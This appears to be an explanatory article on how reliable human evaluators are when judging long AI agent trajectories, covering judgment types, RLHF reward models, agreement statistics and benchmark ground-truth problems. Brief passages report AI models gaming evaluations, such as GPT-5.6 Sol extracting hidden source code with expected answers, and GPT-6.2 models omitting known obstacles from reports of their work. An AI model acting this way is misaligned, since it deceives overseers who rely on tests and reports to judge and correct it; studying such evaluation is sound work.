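# How reliable are human evaluators of long AI transcripts and agent trajectories?

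## What are human evaluators asked to judge in a long AI transcript?

In human evaluation of AI agents, people read the record of what an AI system did and judge it. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a booking system, so that it can work through a task over many steps instead of returning a single answer. Companies use these judgments to train and score agents, and anyone who approves or rejects an agent's work in daily use is also making one. All of this assumes that people who read such a record can tell good work from bad. Whether they can depends a good deal on what kind of judgment they have to make and how long the record is.

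A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a trajectory is the ordered record of that run. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield et al., 2026), a dataset of human verdicts on agents' errors, defines a trajectory as the combined list of user messages, agent messages, tool calls and tool outputs. For agents that operate a screen, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) defines it as an alternating sequence of screenshots and actions, such as clicks, starting and ending with a screenshot. A transcript is the readable text of a trajectory, and a step is one recorded unit of the trajectory. Researchers differ on what counts as one unit, so step counts from different studies are not directly comparable.

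### A short run

Suppose a user wants a weekend in Turin. The run below is invented, and much shorter than most real ones.

| Step | Kind of record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | The user wants a return train from Lyon, out on Friday and back on Sunday, and a hotel near the station, for at most €400 in all. |
| 2 | Reasoning | The agent plans to find the train first and spend what remains on the hotel. |
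| 3 | Action | It searches a rail site for both days. |
| 4 | Tool result | The site returns a list of trains. The cheapest fare is €62, under a column heading that reads "each way". |
| 5 | Reasoning | The agent takes €62 as the price of the return trip and works out that €338 remains for the hotel. |
| 6 | Action | It books the train, and a hotel at €165 a night for two nights. |
| 7 | Tool result | Two confirmations come back, one for €124 and one for €330. |
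| 8 | Final summary | The agent reports a complete booking for €392, within the budget. |

The trip in fact costs €454. Nothing crashed, and no tool returned an error message. An evaluator who reads only step 8 will probably accept the run, while one who adds up the two charges in step 7 will reject it. To explain the failure, the second evaluator has to go back to step 4, notice the column heading and compare it with step 5.

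### Four jobs

In the simplest task, an evaluator sees two outputs and picks the better one. For ordinary chat answers, the evaluators are often crowd workers, who are recruited online and paid by the task or the hour, with experts for specialised subjects. Comparisons involving agents take longer. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three engineers, each with at least three years' experience in machine learning, compared pairs of plans and programs for testing an agent, without knowing which system had produced which plan. They also had the agent's source code and records of its runs to read. Each case took them 68 minutes on average.

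An outcome judgment is a verdict on whether the agent accomplished the task. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students marked 931 runs by agents operating mobile phones as successes or failures. They could replay each run as video and inspect each screenshot, along with the agent's actions and reasoning, before deciding. Outcome judgments can also use other categories. The two evaluators in *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test, chose between safe, unsafe and failed to execute.

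Evaluators need a rule even for a yes-or-no verdict. Rosset and colleagues told theirs to decide whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and then had to settle which departures from the request such a user would forgive. They assumed that the user would accept a restaurant booking made through a different website from the one requested, or a price of $5.95 rounded to $6, but would object if the agent bought a warranty without asking. Overspending by €54 on a weekend in Turin falls somewhere between these cases, though it is hard to excuse when the user stated a limit of €400.

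A process judgment assesses how well the agent carried out the work. Rosset and colleagues compute theirs from a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry a maximum number of points. The score is the points earned divided by the points available on the criteria that apply to the case, so it runs from 0 to 1. An agent that finds the right product but then reaches a login page for which it has no password can earn full marks for process even though the outcome is a failure. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test for agents that use a computer, labels each step with the subgoal it serves, whether that subgoal was feasible at that moment, and whether the step made progress towards it or completed it.

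A result can also look right when the conduct behind it was wrong. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, found such conduct in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. An evaluator who checked only the final answer could pass such a run.

The fourth job is to locate an error, usually in a run the evaluator already knows has failed. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science did this for failed runs, of which 1,140 remained after quality checks. They looked for the root-cause step, the earliest step that introduced a decisive error which no later step repaired. In the Turin run that is step 5. The agent spends the money at step 6 and misreports it at step 8, but both follow from the misreading at step 5. Developers do the same job informally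 when they debug an agent, since a fix at step 6 would leave the cause in place.

In a lighter version of this work, people check errors that an automated judge (a language model that grades another model's work) has already flagged. Pisupati and colleagues gave this task to three professional data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience. The data scientists recorded whether each flag was in the right place with the right explanation, in the right place with a poor explanation, or unwarranted. They did not review runs without a flag, so they could not catch errors in runs where the judge had missed every error.

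### Where the verdicts go

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to use human judgments in training. Reinforcement learning improves a system by rewarding some of its outputs more than others, but nobody can write a formula for much of what people want from a language model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as replacing the hand-written reward with a learned model of people's preferences. Evaluators see two answers to the same request and choose one. Developers collect many of these choices, then adjust the language model to make the kind of answer people chose more likely and the kind they rejected less likely.

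Evaluators cannot rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the evaluators' choices. It gives each answer y to a request x a score r(x, y). Developers commonly relate scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for ranking by pairs, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also takes as its starting point. Under this formula, the probability that an evaluator prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))). Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Developers fit the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, then use the reward model in place of the evaluators. The data record only which answer people chose, with no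 separate information about which was correct.

Outcome and process judgments can serve as rewards too, and researchers also use them in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Often a program can do the scoring. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, a program compares the database at the end of a conversation with the one a correct run would have left. Where no such check exists, either a person has to read the run, or an automated judge reads it and people supply the correct labels for testing the judge. Those labels take a lot of work to produce. For *OSReward* (2026), which tests automated judges of computer-using agents, three people labelled each run independently and further reviewers settled the disagreements. This took roughly 800 hours in all.

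Supervision in use is the least formal setting. A user who gets a request for approval before step 6 has to judge the run before there is a result, and usually has other work to do. Some users have several runs to watch. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to company figures from October 2026 in the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents worked about 45 hours per researcher per day (5.7 eight-hour days). Reading a record often takes less time than producing it, but it is hard to see how one person could read all of that closely.

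### What length changes

In the Turin run, the relevant facts are within five lines of one another. Zhang and colleagues describe a real failure of the same type in which the relevant facts were farther apart. Around step 73, an agent planning a trip entered nightly lodging prices as two-night totals. Later planning and checking steps kept the wrong figure. At one point the system corrected its budget for food and activities, but not for lodging. A reader who saw that correction could easily conclude that the whole budget was now right. When an agent works on a screen, the decisive evidence may appear in only one screenshot among hundreds.

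Later steps also depend on earlier ones, so it is unclear what an evaluator should blame the agent for. Booking the €165 hotel was sensible for an agent that believed €338 remained. Rosset and colleagues write their criteria so that an agent does not lose points again at every later step for one early mistake. Zhang and colleagues leave out steps that merely carry out, spread or expose an existing error, and when one agent instructs another, they place the error in the instruction if it was already there. To apply rules like these, an evaluator has to keep track of what the agent knew at each point. In half of the *LongRCA Bench* runs, at least 48 further steps followed the root cause, and in 28.4% more than 100 did. These numbers measure how much activity followed the root cause, not how far the error spread.

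Evaluators of a long transcript are tempted to start at the end, which is usually a summary by the agent they are judging. The summary is useful as a list of claims to check, but the evidence for them has to come from the rest of the trajectory. Rosset and colleagues list claims of success without evidence among the common failures of computer-using agents, and their automated system gives screenshots precedence over what the agent claims. A summary can also mislead by omission. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, according to which those two models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

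### How long current runs are

Runs in *LongRCA Bench* average 156 recorded steps, compared with 22 in Who&When, an earlier dataset for the same task. Part of the gap may come from different ways of counting steps. Pisupati and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people need about two hours to annotate one run on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs that would each take an experienced engineer about an hour. Their own evaluators, who only had to check flagged errors, needed 20 to 30 minutes per run.

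A more familiar measure of scale is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length is the time a human expert would need. It is neither the agent's running time nor the length of its transcript, so it gives only a rough idea of how much work an evaluator has. In the 2025 paper, the best models had a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, METR had little evidence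 for setting an upper limit on the estimate.

The method has other difficulties. Human working times are uncertain, and ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. A 50% success rate is also a low bar, as Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* when Claude Mythos Preview's horizon reached about 16 hours. At 80% success, the same model's horizon was about 4 hours, according to Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam also looked at data on real work inside two AI companies, where the 80% horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustment, and about nine minutes at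 Google.

Naam attributes part of this gap to the choice of tasks, since benchmarks favour work that a machine can mark as right or wrong. Developers need human evaluators least for that kind of work. METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's own researchers had to judge whether the designs were useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that none were useful.

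## How is an evaluator's reliability measured?

Researchers use the word "reliability" for three different measures. Accuracy is how often an evaluator's verdicts match known right answers. Agreement is how often two or more evaluators give the same verdict. Consistency is how often one evaluator repeats a verdict on seeing the same work again later. METR's researchers had no answer key for the test designs they judged, and in a case like that only agreement and consistency can be measured. A good result on one measure guarantees little about the others. For example, two evaluators who accept every run they see will have perfect agreement and consistency but will miss every error.

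### Accuracy

An evaluator who passes or fails runs can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a flawed run that the evaluator accepts, and a false negative is a sound run that the evaluator rejects. (In medicine a positive result usually means that a test found a problem, so the two terms change places there.) The rates are:

false positive rate = flawed runs accepted / all flawed runs

false negative rate = sound runs rejected / all sound runs

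A single accuracy figure combines the two kinds of error. Suppose 80 of 100 runs are sound. An evaluator who accepts all 100 without reading them is 80% accurate, with a false positive rate of 100%. A careful evaluator who rejects 10% of the sound runs and accepts 40% of the flawed ones judges 72 sound runs and 12 flawed ones correctly, for an accuracy of 84%. The careful evaluator's accuracy is only four points higher, despite catching 12 flawed runs that the other missed.

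The percentage of accepted runs that are flawed also depends on the percentage of all runs that are flawed. The careful evaluator accepts 80 runs, of which 8 (10%) are flawed. If half of all runs had been flawed, the same evaluator with the same error rates would have accepted 65, of which 20 (31%) would be flawed. Developers who train on accepted runs care about this percentage, which depends on the agent as much as on the evaluator.

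### Where the right answers come from

All of these calculations need a ground truth, a set of verdicts researchers treat as correct. For programming tasks, it often comes from hidden tests, which are programs that check the agent's code without the agent seeing them. They take few resources to run and give the same result each time. But a test covers only what its author thought of, and it may require things the task description doesn't mention.

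The SWE-bench family of benchmarks shows that such tests are hard to get right, even when people check them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how professional software developers screened SWE-bench tasks and judged 500 of them to be free of problems. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI abandoned that set because of contamination (benchmark material reaching the models' training data) and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are so strict that they reject correct programs, and others check so little that an incomplete repair passes.

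In that audit, an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Five experienced engineers reviewed each one and marked 249 as broken. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, marked 200. The engineers named tests that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher. Researchers who scored an evaluator's verdicts against these tests would have marked some correct verdicts as wrong.

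A sound test can still check only part of what matters. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes enter an open-source project, reviewed 296 changes written by AI. They would have rejected roughly half of those that had passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. Many of the rejections concerned code style rather than whether the code worked, so they do not prove the tests wrong.

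The other obvious source of right answers is an expert with enough time, and METR checked this source too. It gave the maintainers 47 changes by human programmers that the same projects had already accepted, without saying who had written each one. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. They were working on old versions of the code without their usual automatic checks, and they rated about 85% of the changes as at least four fifths of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was about finishing touches. Still, a researcher who took their verdicts as ground truth would have counted as failures about a third of the changes that the projects had already accepted. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns an acceptance rate of 34% into 50%.

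Researchers sometimes act as the experts themselves. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied crowd workers who marked errors in single answers from language models. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers labelled 300 examples for each type of error, though they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did.

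A researcher who plants an error in the work knows exactly where it is, but planted errors may be easier to see than natural ones. Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers that belonged to a different question, and crowd workers rated these below the answer next to them more than 97% of the time. This shows that the workers were paying attention, but not that they could spot a wrong date in a fluent paragraph. The work may also contain errors that nobody planted, and an evaluator who finds one may be recorded as raising a false alarm.

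Finally, the *OSReward* labels rely on adjudication, in which a further reviewer or a discussion resolves disagreements between independent evaluators. Adjudication catches careless slips well, because two people seldom make the same slip on the same item, but it misses errors that everybody makes, because those cause no disagreement. It also inflates agreement calculated afterwards, since the evaluators have already settled their differences. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an AI assistant should use what it knows of a person's preferences, reports the independent judgments made before adjudication. OpenAI's engineers likewise formed a view of each task before they saw the automatic analysis, but they gave their final label afterwards, so the 74% overlap between their fault categories and the agents' may partly reflect what they had read.

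### Agreement beyond chance

Agreement between evaluators can be measured without ground truth, which is one reason researchers report it so often. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two evaluators give the same verdict, but that share can be high by chance. If nearly all runs are good and both evaluators pass nearly all of them, they will agree on most runs even if they pick the ones to fail at random.

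Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that chance alone would produce, the formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 when the evaluators always agree, 0 when they do no better than chance and negative when they do worse. Suppose two evaluators each pass 90 of 100 runs and agree on 88:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
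| **A passes** | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| **A fails** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If each evaluator passed runs at random 90% of the time, both would pass a run with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the chance agreement, p_e, is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. If each evaluator instead passed 50 runs and failed 50, and they still agreed on 88, chance agreement would fall to 0.5 and kappa would rise to (0.88 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.76.

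The lower figure is also fair in a way, because in the table evaluator B confirmed only four of the ten runs that A failed. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) recommends reporting agreement separately for each category. Here it is 93% for passes and 40% for failures, and anyone who uses evaluators to find failures needs the second figure.

Kappa is uninformative when almost all verdicts are the same. In one *PairPref* check, an annotator accepted all 200 pairs of examples and a colleague accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0 because chance agreement was also 99.5%. One rejection among 400 verdicts was too few to tell whether the two would have recognised the same bad examples.

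Researchers use several measures related to kappa. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two evaluators. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that it is not quite an extension of Cohen's kappa, because it calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled verdicts and ignores that some evaluators are stricter than others. Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa with a different chance term. For pass-or-fail verdicts, that term is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of passes, so it never exceeds one half. In the example with 90 passes, the term is 0.18 and AC1 is 0.85. In the evenly split example, AC1 is 0.76, the same as kappa. The two measures therefore rank the examples in opposite orders, and the choice between them can make a paper look better or worse.

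*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) recommends AC1 as the safer choice in general. Three evaluators classified 57 medical trials, and one question was whether researchers had assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities. Almost every trial had assigned them to individuals. Observed agreement was 84%, and kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88, much closer to the observed agreement. However, AC1 does little to reveal when evaluators agree because they choose the common answer when unsure. The same evaluators also classified each trial's design, and AC1 was 0.78 even though, according to the paper, they did not know enough to tell the rarer designs from the usual one.

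Verbal grades such as "substantial" or "fair" agreement come from a scale made for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1. Small samples can also make kappa estimates imprecise. In a hypothetical example from Vanbelle and colleagues, five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart rate recordings as normal or abnormal. Their kappa is 0.45, but the 95% confidence interval is 0.22 to 0.67, a range from poor to quite good agreement.

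One of those five obstetricians calls 60% of the recordings abnormal, while the others call 30% to 45% abnormal. Excluding this person would raise average agreement from 73% to 88%, but nobody can tell from these figures whether that obstetrician is too anxious or is the only one who sees the problem.

### How shared errors survive a vote

A majority vote is the usual remedy when individual evaluators are unreliable, but how well it works depends on whether their mistakes are independent. Suppose three evaluators each accept 40% of flawed runs. If their mistakes are independent, all three accept a given flawed run with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, and exactly two accept it with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288. The majority therefore accepts 35.2% of flawed runs, a modest improvement on 40% for three times the work.

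| Share of flawed runs each evaluator accepts | Mistakes | Agreement between any two on flawed runs | Share the majority accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Independent | 52% | 35.2% |
| 40% | All on the same runs | 100% | 40% |
| 60% | Independent | 52% | 64.8% |

If all three evaluators have the same blind spot, the panel still accepts 40% of flawed runs after voting. Their agreement on flawed runs rises from 52% to 100%, so someone who saw only the agreement figures would pick the worse panel. Voting makes the result worse when each evaluator independently accepts 60% of flawed runs, because the majority then accepts 64.8%, and larger panels of the same kind would accept more.

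On real panels, evaluators' mistakes fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared. There is good reason to expect overlap on a long transcript, because everyone reads the same account, written by the agent. Three people who read only the final summary of the Turin run would all accept it, and an adjudicator would have no disagreement to settle.

Hosking and colleagues found signs that people judging single answers can agree with each other while missing the same errors. Their crowd workers had an agreement score (AC1) of 0.64 on whether an answer contained factual errors, which they count as good agreement, and 0.94 on whether the model had refused to answer. In a second experiment with a similar set-up, crowd workers reported too few factual errors. Checking a fact takes effort, and people who all skip the check will mostly agree that they saw no error.

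*LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split the judgments into random halves, and estimated the preferences from each half. The reliability between halves was at least 0.966. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the overall preference is reproducible, but not as a ceiling on human performance. Averaging over a large crowd doesn't remove a bias that the whole crowd shares either, and such a bias would appear in both halves.

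### Consistency over time

If there is a right answer, an evaluator who gives different verdicts on the same work a few days apart must have been wrong at least once. Repeated judgments are therefore a useful check even when nobody knows the answer. Researchers seldom collect them, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, reports one such test. Ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), where guessing would have given about half at most. They repeated their choice in 74% of cases where they had first found one answer much better, and in 59% where they had found it slightly better. With so few comparisons, that gap could be due to chance, but the researchers kept only the strong preferences for testing their reward model.

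These participants were judging answers to their own questions by taste, so a changed mind was not necessarily a mistake. Repeated judgments also help separate noise from real differences of opinion. Participants in *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) chose suitable actions for a household robot or similar machine. Each labeled the same scenes twice, and the researchers gave more weight to those who repeated their choices. If two participants disagree with each other but are each consistent, they probably want different things.

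An annotator can be consistent and still judge the wrong thing. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) gives the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and so looks perfectly consistent, even if the developers meant something else. For routine work, the paper suggests repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. This takes little time when each item is one short answer. At the pace of the evaluators in *Counsel*, the repeats would take each person five to ten extra hours, and evaluators might well remember a run that had taken them half an hour.

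### A study of inconsistent annotators

The same position paper contains the best-known recent attempt to measure how inconsistency affects RLHF data. Its evidence concerns single exchanges and harm ratings, not agent trajectories. In one dataset of scores for chatbot answers, an annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one annotator's scores for an identical exchange differed by 15 points or more. Because they had searched for such cases, their findings show how much a person's scores can vary but not how often this happens.

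Ghafouri and colleagues' main result comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The dataset contains no answers from a model. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and labeled each request harmful or not by majority, with the cutoff at 50. Drawing the panels only from the more consistent annotators, instead of from all of them, flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests. Their appendix gives the number as 17 requests.

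The researchers grouped the requests by theme, measured how widely one person's ratings varied within a theme, and divided that by the variation in random selections of the same person's ratings. A high ratio counts as "inconsistent" in this calculation. Nobody rated the same request twice, so a high ratio can come from careless rating or from a person seeing that two requests on the same theme differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

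The filter was also coarse, since it removed every annotator above the median, about half of them. Any large change to a small panel will flip some labels, and 11 flipped when Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the less consistent half. Their other headline figure is a 13.2-point shift in the average harm rating, which is the gap between the two halves. If the halves were equal in size, dropping one would move the overall average by about half that gap.

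Annotators whose ratings varied more also rated requests as less harmful on average (a correlation of −0.65). Because the variation leans in one direction, adding annotators would not average it out as it would random noise. The researchers could not predict who would be inconsistent from age, education, politics or personality, so developers cannot avoid the problem by recruiting on those traits. Harm ratings have no answer key, so the study does not establish which set of labels was right. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be any better.

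## How often do evaluators agree on whether an agent succeeded?

In published studies of full agent runs, two people who judge the same run agree on whether the agent succeeded between about 80% and 99% of the time. These percentages are not directly comparable because the studies used different agents, tasks and instructions. Evaluators ought to agree more often on whether an agent booked the right hotel than on how harmful a request sounds, because the first question is more factual.

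AgentRewardBench, one of the larger collections, contains 1,302 runs by web agents that experts labelled as successes or failures. Rosset and colleagues report its agreement figure and also collected their own human verdicts, called CUAVerifierBench. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice and repair their earlier mistakes in long desktop tasks. Its evaluators marked each item of a rubric, and a run counted as complete only if every item passed.

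| Study | Question | Runs | Evaluators | Instructions | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | Did a phone agent succeed? | 931 | Two to four per run, from nine graduate students | Review the whole run, then choose success or failure | 88.4%, averaged over pairs |
| AgentRewardBench | Did a web agent succeed? | 1,302 labelled | Experts | Judge the outcome, not the process | 89.3% |
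| *LPS-Bench* | Did an agent stay safe? | 216 | Two members of the research project | Apply a criterion written for that case | 97.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | Did a desktop agent complete the whole task? | 30% sample of three agents' runs | Two per run, from ten graduate students in AI | Mark every item of a rubric | 98.6%, 97.7% and 89.2% (kappa 0.86, 0.88 and 0.77), the last two doubtful |
| Rosset and colleagues | Did a web agent succeed? | 103 | Two per run, from outside the company | Decide whether a reasonable user would consider the task done | 79.6% (kappa 0.57) |

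The figures for two agents, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and EvoCUA-32B, are doubtful. For each, Hu and colleagues report the same percentage agreement between two people as they report elsewhere between people and an automated judge. For EvoCUA-32B, the kappas also match. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely. If it is an error, only the figures for the third agent, OpenCUA-72B, measure agreement between two people.

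### Why the figures differ

Some of the spread in percent agreement comes from the share of runs that succeeded. The phone agents succeeded in 52.8% of runs, so chance agreement is about 50%, and 88.4% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.77. In AgentRewardBench only 27% of the labels are successes, so chance agreement is about 60%, and 89.3% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.73. (Both calculations assume that each evaluator passed runs at the same rate as the final labels.) AgentRewardBench therefore has a slightly lower kappa despite its higher percent agreement. The effect is much larger for OpenCUA-72B, where 98.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.86 imply that chance agreement was about 90% and only about one run in twenty passed.

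Specific criteria also help. In one *LPS-Bench* case, a user asks for tickets to a show for "the product leads" and tells the agent to log in with the office credentials. The criterion requires the agent to notice, before booking anything, that nobody has said who the product leads are and that several office accounts exist. The evaluators only had to check whether the agent asked the user a question. They also had a rule that a run was "unsafe" if the agent did something unsafe before a technical failure. Without it, two careful people could easily choose different labels for the same run.

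Whoever writes such criteria makes part of the judgment. For *LPS-Bench*, AI agents drafted the criteria and human experts reviewed them. If a criterion leaves out a hazard, both evaluators may pass the run. A criterion can also be too strict. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that had to find a concert in Nashville and songs by its performers. An early version of their automatically written rubric also required ticket information and web links, which the user had not requested. The run scored 5 out of 9 and failed, and two evaluators applying that rubric faithfully would have agreed on this wrong verdict. Under a corrected version, the run scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

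The evaluators' background probably matters too, though its effect is hard to separate from other factors. The two *LPS-Bench* evaluators worked on agents and agent safety and were part of the project, so they could have developed a shared understanding of what "unsafe" meant. Many of the 216 verdicts were probably also easy, because two of the three agents they evaluated performed poorly. On the full benchmark, the automated judge rated fewer than one in six of those two agents' runs as safe. The evaluators in CUAVerifierBench practised on ten runs with known answers and had a rubric, but they still had the lowest agreement in the table. Their outcome question was more open, because they had to judge what a reasonable user would accept rather than whether every item on the rubric had passed.

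Some tasks have no agreed standard of success. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where the 2025 NeurIPS conference is taking place. The conference had a secondary venue in Mexico City, and it is unclear whether an answer that omits it is good enough. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* found 22 runs out of 931 where at least four of five automated judging methods contradicted the human label with both of the language models it examined. The paper suggests that these runs are ambiguous. Many of them may be, but the human label could also be wrong when at least eight of the ten automated judgments contradict it.

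None of these studies changed one factor while keeping the others fixed, so we can't tell from them how much a better rubric or a longer training session would raise agreement.

### Judging the same run twice

CUAVerifierBench gives a closer view of how firm outcome judgments are, because its evaluators judged each run twice. Rosset and colleagues built an automated judge called the Universal Verifier, which checks an agent's claims against the screenshots that bear on each criterion. To test it, they took 106 runs by Fara-7B, a small model that operates a web browser, on tasks such as finding a used car or a cleaning service. The company Browserbase managed the evaluators. (A further 140 runs, which in-house experts labelled, make up the other part of the dataset.)

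In the first round, the evaluators saw the task, the trajectory and the rubric without any scores. Each evaluator independently decided whether the agent had succeeded and whether its process was sound, and scored the process from 0 to 1. In the second round, they saw the verifier's verdict, its scores and the reasons for them, and said whether they agreed. When a run's two evaluators disagreed, a third opinion decided the label.

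In the blind round, 103 runs had exactly two evaluators, who disagreed on the outcome in 21 of them. They disagreed more about process, where their yes-or-no verdicts matched in 72.8% of runs (kappa 0.45). When the researchers turned the process scores into verdicts, with a pass mark of 0.8, agreement was 68.9% (kappa 0.36). Because the same people judged both outcome and process on the same runs, this is better evidence than any comparison between studies that process is harder to agree on. Some of the disagreement comes from the pass mark, since scores of 0.75 and 0.85 count as opposite verdicts although they are close. The two scores for a run differed by 0.21 on average.

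After seeing the verifier's reasoning, the evaluators changed 34 outcome verdicts (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. Agreement between evaluators rose slightly, from 79.6% to 82.5%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.57 to 0.53 because failures had become more common. The published figures imply that individual evaluators judged about 39% of runs successful before the changes and 25% after, which raises chance agreement from about 53% to 63%. The evaluators also changed 25 process verdicts, 21 of them to match a failure the verifier had reported, but they disagreed about process in as many runs as before.

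The changes had a large effect on the final labels. Rosset and colleagues publish rates rather than counts, but the following counts reproduce their rates for all 106 runs:

| | Blind round | After seeing the verifier's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that the evaluators passed | 29 | 17 |
| Runs that the evaluators passed and the verifier failed | 18 | 6 |
| Runs that the evaluators failed and the verifier passed | 4 | 4 |

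Fara-7B's success rate is 27% by the first set of labels and 16% by the second, so anyone comparing it with another agent would need to know which set the researchers used.

The choice of labels also affects the paper's main claim, that the verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. That claim rests on a kappa of 0.58 between the verifier and the human labels, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between evaluators. But the 0.58 uses labels from the second round, when the evaluators had already read the verifier's arguments. Against the blind labels, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, well below the agreement between evaluators. These are not quite the same measure, since the verifier is compared with a panel's combined label and the evaluators are compared with each other individually.

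### Missed failures or deference?

Rosset and colleagues interpret the changed verdicts as failures that the evaluators had missed. The evaluators may instead have gone along with the machine's verdict because it was confident and gave detailed reasons. Either explanation would produce many changes from success to failure, since this verifier marks most runs as failures.

One evaluator's account supports the first interpretation. In a task about neighbourhood maps in Brooklyn, the agent found the right page and extracted the map names but never gave them to the user. In another, the user wanted the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the filters correctly, and the evaluator at first trusted the result, but the filtered listings showed a cheaper car. Anyone can confirm these errors from the record. In a third task, about UPS collection points, the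 agent listed services that appeared in none of the screenshots. The evaluator had accepted them because they sounded like normal UPS services, and came to see the earlier verdicts as "rewarding plausibility over verified completion".

That last case is less clear-cut than the Porsche. The services may well have been available, and a user might have been satisfied. The verifier counts any claim without evidence as a failure, and the evaluator adopted that rule by accepting the verifier's objection. A similar question arose over a cleaning service. The agent filtered for weekly cleaning on one platform, then recommended a provider from a different source without confirming that it came weekly. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore reflect a stricter standard rather than a fact the evaluator had overlooked.

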